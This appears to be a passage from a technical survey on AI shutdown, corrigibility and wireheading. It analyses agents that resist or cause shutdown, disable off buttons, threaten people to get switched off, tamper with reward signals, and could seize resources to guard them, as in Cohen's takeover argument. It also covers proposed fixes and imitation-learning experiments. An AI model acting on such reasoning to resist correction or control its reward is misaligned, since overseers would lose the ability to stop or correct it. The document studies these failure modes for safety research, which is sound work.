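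Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. AIXI considers some programs that stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. When a program stops predicting, this may mean only that it has nothing to predict, not that the agent will die.

They therefore consider treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent assumes the worst of all the ways to distribute it among possible continuations. This rule uses a *Choquet integral*, which here equals the lowest expected utility over these distributions. The table applies both interpretations to the perilous environment, first with the original rewards and then with 3 subtracted from each.

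| What the agent assumes when predictions stop | Rewards 1 and 2: safe | Rewards 1 and 2: risky | Rewards −2 and −1: safe | Rewards −2 and −1: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It dies and gets 0 from then on | 1 | 0.67 | −2 | −0.33 |
| It gets the lowest possible reward from then on | 1 | 1.33 | −2 | −1.67 |

An agent that equates silence with death avoids the risk in the first case and takes it in the second. An agent that treats silence as ignorance takes the risk in both, because it expects to keep receiving at least the lower reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not affect this agent's choice, because it assumes that every history continues forever. The two interpretations give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0.

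Wyeth and Hutter also let designers assign a utility to each history that ends, so death can have any value instead of an automatic 0. An optimal policy still exists if utility is continuous. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the real chance of death, but they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Until someone settles how to interpret the missing probability, the results on self-preservation and suicide apply to only one way of building a universal agent.

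### A button that the agent can influence

So far, shutdown has been an action the agent takes or avoids. In practice, people will want to switch an agent off themselves, and the agent may be able to influence whether they do. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for a corrigible agent. It should tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

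The philosopher Elliott Thornley works with a narrower version, in which the agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved a theorem about an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thorstad explains that the theorem's assumptions include that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by predicting its later choices, and doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

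Suppose an agent completes 4 tasks if people shut it down early and 10 if they let it run. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, the chance of early shutdown is 50%. It can reduce this to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change takes as long as one task. The table shows how four kinds of agent would value these options.

| What the agent maximizes | Leave the button alone | Prevent pressing | Cause pressing |
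|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of tasks | 7 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Number of tasks, corrected by utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Number of tasks, with fixed weights for early and late shutdown | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The ordinary maximizer in the first row interferes with the button because running longer lets it complete more tasks. The other three rows show designs meant to change this.

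Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what the agent can learn from a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once people ask it to.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that continuing will cause a disaster worth −50, and otherwise continuing is worth 1. Stopping is worth 0. Continuing then has an expected value of 0.49, so the agent should continue. But suppose people would ask it to stop in 90% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. After a request, the probability of disaster rises to about 48%, and the expected value of continuing falls to about −23. The agent should then stop, even though it has no preference for obedience.

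*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops this approach as an "assistance game", in which an agent tries to satisfy human preferences that it learns from a person's signals, including an instruction to shut down or continue. The approach works only if the agent cares about the harm that worries people. If the disaster in the example doesn't matter to the agent, no request will make it stop. Thorstad replies that it is a strong assumption that an agent would be this unconcerned, and that those who expect catastrophic resistance need to defend it. Designers who can't be sure an agent cares have reason to look for an approach that doesn't depend on its caring.

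### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong suggested and Soares and colleagues analysed in detail, compensates the agent for being switched off. The agent has a normal utility function N for when nobody presses the button and another, S, that favours shutting down properly after a press. If someone presses it, the agent also receives a correction:

θ = E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

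Suppose the probability of a press is p. The agent's expected utility is then

p (E[S | pressed] + θ) + (1 − p) E[N | not pressed] = E[N | not pressed]

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the probability p, so the agent gains nothing by changing p. In the example, it expects a utility of 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it spends time interfering. Once someone presses the button, the correction is fixed, and the agent can increase its utility only by shutting down properly.

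However, the agent still cares about what a press would reveal. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether its work is worth 10 or 4. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 7. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the work is worth 4, then the work is always worth 10 when the button is not pressed. The agent would give up almost 3 units of utility to arrange this. Soares and colleagues call this *managing the news*, because the agent improves what it will learn without improving its prospects.

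Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. If the button's copper wire would add 0.01 to the value of its work, the agent removes the wire, since it loses no utility by disabling the button. It has no reason to give new machines a button either. Utility indifference therefore removes the motive to resist shutdown but does not meet the conditions about repairing and preserving the means of control.

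### Agents whose only goal is to shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI system the single final goal of being shut down. People would control the switch and shut the system down as a reward for finished work. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, and if it became able to reach the switch, it would turn itself off. This sudden shutdown would also be a warning that it had gained a dangerous ability.

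Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar tripwire for an agent with negative rewards. Once the agent became competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so instead of improving itself further. They note that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to end itself would be a considerable challenge.

An agent that wants to be shut down is useful only while it can't bring that about. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, because it will shut itself down instead of working. If people keep the switch out of its reach, the agent may try to make them press it, perhaps by threatening them. In the table, the agent that maximizes its chance of early shutdown causes the switch to be pressed.

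Whether an agent that seeks shutdown works honestly or makes threats can depend on its patience. Suppose ten steps of honest work have a 95% chance of leading to shutdown, while two steps of threats have a 90% chance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, work is worth 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.33, and threats are worth 0.9 × 0.9², or about 0.73. Work is better only if γ is above about 0.993. Designers could also promise never to give in to threats, but the agent would have to believe them.

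The model's absorbing state may also describe a real off switch poorly, since people can turn a machine back on. If the agent gains utility for every moment it spends off, it has a reason to make restarting impossible, perhaps by destroying its hardware or stopping the people who might restart it. If its goal is only to have been shut down once, a restart doesn't matter to it and the goal is satiable, although an agent that doubts whether its shutdown will count might still take precautions first.

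### Preferences only between equal lengths

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. Such agents have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A POST agent may prefer completing ten tasks to completing nine if shutdown comes at the same time either way. It has no preference between two trajectories that end at different times, however many tasks it completes in each.

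In Thornley's proposal, the agent has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, and no improvement to either creates one. If it has to choose between a guaranteed short trajectory and a guaranteed long one, it picks at random. An agent that valued the two equally would prefer the long one if one task were added to it, and might then resist shutdown. The proposed agent's preferences are *incomplete*, so a single utility function can't represent them all.

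In practice, an agent can rarely be certain when shutdown will come, so resisting or allowing it only changes the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. The button example, in which shutdown comes either early or late, illustrates how a POST agent compares such options.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Tasks if shutdown is early | Tasks if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 |
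| Prevent pressing | 10% | 3 | 9 |

The agent compares 4 with 3 and 10 with 9. Leaving the button alone is better for both lengths, so the agent doesn't interfere. It ignores the 50% and the 10%, the figures that lead an ordinary maximizer to resist.

The argument assumes that competent agents won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between them. Someone who has no preference between five flavours of ice cream, for example, wouldn't bribe the seller to fix a draw that decides which one they get. A POST agent likewise has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so under this assumption it wouldn't give anything up to make one length more likely than another.

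If neither option is better for both lengths, the agent needs a way to combine them. With some further assumptions, it chooses the option with the highest value of

w₁ × utility if shutdown is early + w₂ × utility if shutdown is late

An ordinary maximizer weights the outcomes of early and late shutdown by their probabilities under each option. A POST agent uses the same two weights for every option, so it acts as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. It can still make long-term investments. For example, if one plan produces 1 unit now and nothing later, and another produces nothing now and 3 units later, then with equal weights the first is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and the second is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent chooses the second.

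Thorstad mainly objects that the design gives up too much performance. Running longer is often good, and people may want an agent to arrange it. He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you will be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

In one of his examples, an agent in a small grid collects coins for two steps, but can press a button to continue for three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length presses it only about half the time, even if the longer game offers far more. If the short game gave 1 coin and the long one 100, this agent would average 50.5 coins instead of 100. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train such agents, acknowledge that their measure of usefulness compares an agent only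 with the best it could do in the same number of steps.

Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. Suppose honest work earns 1 dollar today and theft earns 2. The agent earns another 100 dollars tomorrow if it is still running, but the chance of being shut down first is 1% after honest work and 99% after theft. The POST agent steals, because theft earns more if it is shut down (2 dollars rather than 1) and more if it isn't (102 rather than 101). An agent that maximizes expected earnings would work honestly, because it expects 100 dollars from honest work and only 3 from theft. Defenders reply that people can switch the reckless agent off and retrain it to dislike theft, since it won't spend resources to stop them. That helps only if the damage done before shutdown is small enough to repair.

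The agent could still escape shutdown in some ways. An agent that builds a factory in the most convenient place might happen to cover the only off switch, which is a reason to install several. It may also manage the news, as under utility indifference, if it can commit itself before the news arrives using few resources. For example, it could build a robot that prevents shutdown only if a coin lands heads. Once it has seen the coin, it no longer has a reason to spend resources on resistance. The proposal therefore protects better against deliberate resistance that uses up resources than against resistance that uses none.

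## What an agent does once it controls its own reward

An agent that can interfere with its off switch may also be able to interfere with its reward. *Wireheading* means gaining reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves and neglected natural rewards such as food.

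One prediction is that an agent would become inert and harmless after fixing its reward at the maximum, since it could gain nothing more. The other is that it would never stop acting, because something might always lower the reward again.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives conditions under which wireheading is the best plan. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, available in every state, always produces an observed reward of 1, while every action that works on the task has an expected reward of at most some fixed number below 1. If that number is 0.8, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in expected reward each time it works on the task. It can't make up the loss later, because it could have had a reward of 1 at every later step too. An optimal agent therefore takes the action that guarantees 1 at every step, whatever its discount factor.

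In this model, no one can take the reward signal away from the agent, so it has nothing to guard against. The two predictions differ for agents that could lose control of it.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models control over the signal as a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program converts the world's output into the agent's observations. The agents are idealized learners similar to AIXI, and they have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

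| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | Sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
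| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible models of its world | Avoids using it consistently |

The reward-seeker has to be confident enough that the box is real. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and r the reward it expects per step without the box. Using the box gives 1 if the box is real, so it is worth at least P. Not using it gives r if the box is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once

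P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that is already doing well needs more certainty before it switches. The threshold is 1/2 for an agent that expects nothing from honest work, 2/3 if r is 0.5, and about 0.91 if r is 0.9. An agent may switch below these thresholds, because the comparison assumes that honest work would earn a perfect reward if there were no box.

The goal-seeker's utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps but the box can display a convincing success in three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³/2¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker in effect builds itself a dark room. The knowledge-seeker has no such use for the box, because it can't learn anything new about the outside world from the output of a program it wrote itself.

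The reward is only one part of what the reward-seeker observes, so it can set that part and still see everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations of the world, and can then no longer see it. This difference matters when something can harm the agent.

### Agents that can lose their code

Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the world, where the environment can read and change it. They compare the reward-seeker with a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

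In the simplest case, the only program that can replace the agent is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The optimal reward-seeker keeps its reward at 1 while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces it. Reward and survival therefore always go together. Since the reward-seeker and the survival-seeker also look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

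The equivalence would fail if the simpleton also set the reward to 1, because the survival agent would still resist replacement but the reward-seeker would have no reason to. The argument also assumes that the agent already knows its world. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

Even a survival agent doesn't necessarily stay busy. In one example, an action deletes the agent's code for one step and restores it. The agent eventually gives up that action for good, even if the action later becomes harmless. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box there for as long as it needs. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, since looking out for danger exposes it to observations it can't predict. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code,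 but survival alone gives it no utility, so it keeps investigating the world.

### What protection is worth

How much would an agent with a fixed reward gain by protecting it? Suppose it receives 1 per step for up to T steps, and after each step there is a chance p that something interrupts it for good. Its expected total is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p

| Chance of interruption per step | Expected total over 1,000 steps | Expected total over one step | Discounted total with γ = 0.9 and no time limit |
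|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 632 | 1 | 9.911 |
| 0.0001 | 952 | 1 | 9.991 |
| 0.00001 | 995 | 1 | 9.999 |
| 0.000001 | 999.5 | 1 | 10.000 |

Over 1,000 steps, the first tenfold reduction in risk adds about 320 to the agent's total reward, and the agent would give up almost 200 steps of reward to get it. With a horizon of one step, the agent gains nothing from the reduction, and with γ = 0.9 it gains 0.08. In either case, it wouldn't give up even one step of reward.

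Later reductions add much less, as with the paperclip maker's repeated checks. If each tenfold reduction required ten steps without reward, the agent with 1,000 steps would make two reductions and then stop. An ordinary agent has to interrupt the work that earns its reward to protect itself. But a wireheaded agent that has fixed its reward at 1 collects it whatever else it does, so it loses no reward by building defences. This is the best reason to expect endless activity.

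Protecting the signal can still be risky. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step and has a 0.00001 chance per step of losing the signal. It could remove that risk entirely by seizing control of its surroundings, but there is a 1% chance that people would notice and shut it down at once. Over 1,000 steps, it could gain at most 5 and would risk losing about 10, so it should do nothing. Over a million steps, its expected total is about 100,000 if it does nothing and 990,000 if it tries, so the longer horizon makes the same agent extremely dangerous.

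The result also depends on the zero point of reward. If rewards range from −1 to 0, an agent that has fixed its signal at 0 loses nothing by being destroyed, because death also counts as 0. It would still resist people who wanted to restore the original signal, because that would bring back negative rewards.

### The case for inertness

Suppose the agent permanently changes the signal, so that it expects a reward of 1 at every future step whatever happens, even if someone destroys its body. Every plan then has the same value, as it does for an agent that has completed a satiable goal. Maximizing reward therefore doesn't determine what the agent does, and it could still do harm.

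A physical signal can rarely be this secure, but an agent that can edit its own program might make itself *expect* the maximum in every possible future, and it would then stop guarding the signal. A far-sighted agent would predict this and judge the edit by its current expectations. In the example above, it would reject the edit because it would expect 632 if its edited self took no precautions and 952 if it stayed unedited and took them. An agent that understood itself less well might make the edit anyway.

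An agent may also damage its ability to plan. Many planning methods treat reward as external to the world the agent models. An agent that plans this way can't represent the possibility that damage to its hardware would lower its reward, so it has no reason to protect the hardware after rewiring it. The agent may also destroy the link between plans and expected reward that guided its choices. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker avoids these problems because it is defined to keep its ability to reason.

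Learning can stall too. Africa and Ting's training method reinforces a response according to how much its reward exceeds a running average of earlier rewards. If the reward stays at 1, the average approaches 1 and the difference approaches 0. Further training then has almost no effect, and the system keeps whatever habits it had. This gives some support to inertness for systems that act on learned habits, although a system that had already learned to plan ahead would keep doing so.

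Short horizons remove the motive most directly, as the one-step column of the table shows. But developers often want agents that plan over long periods, and those agents lack this protection.

### When the signal has a limited amount to give

Some reward signals limit the total reward an agent can collect. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an agent three needs, each starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's *drive* is the sum of the squares of its needs, which is 0.75 at the start. Its reward at each step is the fall in its drive, so a rise gives a negative reward. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the total can't exceed 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise this limit.

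Metoyer adds an action that resets all the needs to zero. Using it gives a reward of 0.75 immediately, but using it again gives reward only for needs that have grown since. The agent can also earn up to about 1 by finishing a task, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. In each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer sampled for each of two tasks, at least one plan that finished the task was worth more than 0.75. When the reset was available, the best of the plans Metoyer compared used it once or twice and still finished the task.

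Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did much worse. With the reset available, their choices stayed close to random, and they learned the key-and-door task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 for each press was enough for them to learn the task every time. The better plan was therefore still hard to learn, even though the limit on the reward made wireheading a poor plan in the long run.

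### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control its reward and would keep acting once it had control. Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument in The Conversation with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward.

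The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. To find out, the agent can put paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis. From then on, it tries to make the camera see a 1 forever. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, because more energy could always reduce the risk of damage from asteroids, cosmic rays or people.

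In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions and discusses how each might fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It pursues goals from its training without asking where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It is too pessimistic to experiment, or stays close to imitating people |
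| It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the physical signal | It has only ever seen chess boards, so "reward comes from winning" is much simpler |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | It looks only a short way ahead |
| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, if it has enough possible actions | People isolate it physically together with its operator |
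| It can probably beat a less capable agent in any contest that can be won | It isn't advanced enough |

Whether the fourth assumption holds depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step, thinks there is a 10% chance that reward follows the camera, and needs ten steps without reward to set up the paper. If reward does follow the camera, the agent gets 1 at every later step. Otherwise it still gets 0.5. Testing is worthwhile only if the agent looks more than 110 steps ahead.

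The first four assumptions support the conclusion that the agent will try to control its reward. The last two concern whether it could succeed against human opposition. An agent could satisfy the first four and still leave people alone if it were too weak to win or if trying would put its reward at greater risk. Cohen says the argument applies only to AI systems that could take over the world if they tried, not to those merely at human level.

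### Whether trained agents value reward

Turner, who also worked on the theorems about power-seeking, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, so training doesn't normally produce agents that want reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was attending to the rubbish at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead of the rubbish. A robot that values tidiness therefore has a reason not to press it.

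Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs usually require the agent to keep trying every action. Turner replies that real-world agents won't explore so thoroughly, for the same reason that people don't have to try every drug. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, because it is defined as a reward maximizer, but doubts that trained systems approach AIXI as they improve.

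Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and deliberately do that. Cohen thinks an agent with this strategy would also consider it outside the games. Defenders of Turner's view reply that people also study how to score points in a new game, without valuing points above everything else. Cohen responds that the agent's deeper reasons don't matter if it pursues reward in either case. But they do matter if it has to choose between reward and something it values more, as the robot does when it considers the button.

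The two sides have partly different systems in mind. Turner limited his argument to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner has since become less confident in his assumption that systems would develop other values before they learned what reward was, because language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still expects that ordinary training won't produce a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

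### Removing the incentive

If designers can't rely on training to prevent wireheading, they could build an agent that gains nothing from it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. A chess program of this kind would use its rewards to learn which positions people count as wins, then aim for those positions.

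This change isn't enough by itself. Suppose the program assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to it being worth 1. Playing on leads to a neutral position worth 0. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1, the "evidence" will indicate that losing is worth 1. The program would then expect a utility of 1 from losing, so it would tamper with the evidence instead of the reward.

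Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has two ways to predict the reward r in a state s. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report r, and C(r | s) is the probability that s really deserves r, given its beliefs about the utility function. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

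If the program loses and rigs its sensor, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it 1/3. The rule forbids this action without the designer having to list which actions count as tampering.

Under any allowed action, the agent's expected belief after seeing the reward equals its present belief. It can still learn from the actual reward, but it can't plan to learn something convenient. The value of an action a is then

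V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program plays on.

In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with a false reward of 3, the highest possible. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the signal was accurate.

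The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in a realistic system. The proof does not rule out wireheading that happens by accident or that someone else causes. If the method worked, the agent would have no reason to guard a false signal, but it might still act forever to pursue the utility function it had learned.

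*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes between an agent changing its reward function and feeding that function false inputs. An agent that judges future plans by its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting it. The agent may still gain by giving the function false inputs, for instance by holding a picture in front of a camera. Cohen objects that the proposed remedy for false inputs requires people to give the agent an accurate model of its environment, which they don't have.

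*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes isolating the agent in a sealed room with a human operator. Anything that threatens the seal ends the episode, and the agent considers only the current episode's rewards. Given a further formal assumption, it eventually learns that changing the outside world won't affect those rewards, so it has no incentive to protect them by gaining power there.

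A more recent paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), proposes making the agent wary of new schemes. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Suppose L is 100 and the agent already gets 0.9 per step. A new scheme that promises 1 per step isn't worth trying if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of bringing −100 per step instead. The agent has far more to lose than to gain, like an AI system whose modest preferences people already satisfy.

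If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. The mentor also explores at random times, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that if a sufficiently short program can recognize some kind of event, the agent won't be the first to cause it through its own planning. If covering the camera is such an event, the agent won't cover it unless a mentor has done so first. The guarantee doesn't cover tampering that only a long program could recognize.

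## Experiments on ending, looping and bounded goals

Subtracting a constant from every reward can turn an optimal robot that patrols forever into one that switches itself off. Designers sometimes make such a change without noticing. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found one in several popular methods of *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward function.

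The behaviour of trained agents can show whether training pushes them in the direction the theory predicts, but it can't prove or refute a theorem about optimal agents, because trained agents aren't optimal. The effect of training is easiest to judge in tasks small enough for us to work out the best behaviour, especially if researchers change only the reward.

### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

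*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a 2016 method, trains an agent together with a second program called a discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a step, meaning a state and an action, came from an expert and not the agent. The agent's reward for the step increases with D, so the agent learns to behave like the expert.

Three formulas for this reward are common:

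| Formula | Possible rewards |
|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive |
| log D | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Positive if D is above 1/2, negative if it is below |

All three formulas rank individual steps in the same order, but they can differ in whether they encourage an agent to end an episode. The usual programs add no reward after an episode ends, which gives the absorbing state a reward of 0. Always-positive rewards therefore encourage the agent to keep the episode going (*survival bias*), while always-negative rewards encourage it to finish (*termination bias*).

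In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. If the agent steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing, half of its four steps lead from 1 to 2. That is the same share as the expert's, so a fully trained discriminator gives that step D = 1/2. A quarter of the agent's steps lead to the goal, compared with half of the expert's, so D = 2/3 for the step to the goal. The expert never steps back, so D = 0 for the step from 2 to 1.

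With base-10 logarithms, the always-positive formula gives these steps rewards of 0.30, 0.48 and 0. If γ is 0.99, a standard value, the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour is worth 1.06, so the agent does better by taking the detour than by copying the expert exactly. With these rewards, the detour is better for any γ above about 0.73.

### A learned reward for the end

To see how strong the bias was, Kostrikov and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that gets points for moving forward and staying upright. They fixed D at 1/2 for every step, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did and learned nothing about the expert. It still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent that had learned to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper gives 1 point for each upright step and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps,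 so an agent could score that much just by not falling over, and survival bias can be mistaken for successful imitation in tasks like this.

The same bias is harmful when the agent should finish. In two other tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrated both tasks. When every step earned a positive reward and ending earned none, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

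The remedy is to let the discriminator judge the ending too. The researchers add an absorbing state to the records of both the expert and the agent, with a flag that marks it as the end. If the expert's episodes end there, the discriminator learns to rate that state as expert-like. The agent then receives a learned reward, r_end, at every step after the episode, so ending is worth an additional

γ r_end / (1 − γ)

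In the three-state example, suppose D is also 1/2 for the absorbing state, so that r_end is 0.30. The agent gains only 0.29 from the detour but loses about 0.59 by delaying the end by two steps, so copying the expert is the better plan. On the arm tasks, the corrected agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations, although they were noisy and not always optimal.

The formula that allows both signs gives mostly negative rewards early in training, because the discriminator easily distinguishes the clumsy agent from the expert and D is close to 0. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents often learned to end their episodes early to avoid these penalties instead of imitating the expert.

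### Three states and two signs

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the example into two tests that isolate the bias. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, where it can either go back or end the episode by moving to a terminal state. An episode lasts at most ten steps. In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of 1, so the agent should go back and forth until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives −1, so it should end the episode at the first opportunity.

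The researchers trained each algorithm 15 times, for 500,000 steps each time. They gave the imitation learners demonstrations from an optimal expert.

| Program | EarlyTerm+ (staying is best) | EarlyTerm− (leaving is best) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, from the *imitation* library | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, from the Stable Baselines library | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
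| GAIL, from Justin Fu's code | Worse than random | Matches the expert |
| Learning from preferences | From random to expert level, depending on the run | From random to expert level, depending on the run |

All three GAIL programs are supposed to implement the same method. Each matched the expert in one world and did worse than random in the other, even though the two worlds differ only in the sign of the reward. Two of the programs would have looked perfect if tested only on EarlyTerm+. The worlds have so few states that task difficulty can't explain the failures, which makes this the clearest experimental evidence that how a program treats endings can determine whether an agent stops.

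The preference learner infers rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The clips were all the same length, and every step had the same reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The agent kept the random reward estimate it started with, which could favour either staying or leaving. The same problem can arise in larger tasks, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, and that constant may determine whether the agent should finish.

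### Tasks that can end in failure

An episode can also end because the agent has made success impossible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tests imitation learners on five small grid worlds. Two of them, Empty and DoorKey, end only when the agent succeeds or time runs out. In Empty the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and unlock a door. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor the agent must open the red door and none of the three others, in RedBlueDoors it must open a red door before a blue one, and in DistShift it must reach a goal without touching lava.

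They trained three agents with each method and ran each agent 20 times. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, with D fixed at 1/2 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
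| Either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With always-positive rewards, the agents stayed in the world until time ran out. With always-negative rewards and D fixed at 1/2, the agents received no information about the expert but still solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the penalties. In GoToDoor, agents with the same negative rewards tended to open the nearest door, whatever its colour.

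Kostrikov's correction succeeded only 26% of the time in GoToDoor, about the same as choosing one of the four doors at random. The correction represents every ending with the same flag and sets everything else to zero. If most of the value comes from having finished, the agent gains little by opening the right door. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, which may explain some of the gap.

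They recommend the formula that allows both signs, which they call *neutral*. To explain why it works, they imagine a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of 1 for each step the expert would take. If wrong steps give 0, an agent can follow the expert until one step before the goal, and then alternate between a wrong step and a right one forever. This is worth more than finishing if

γ / (1 − γ²) > 1

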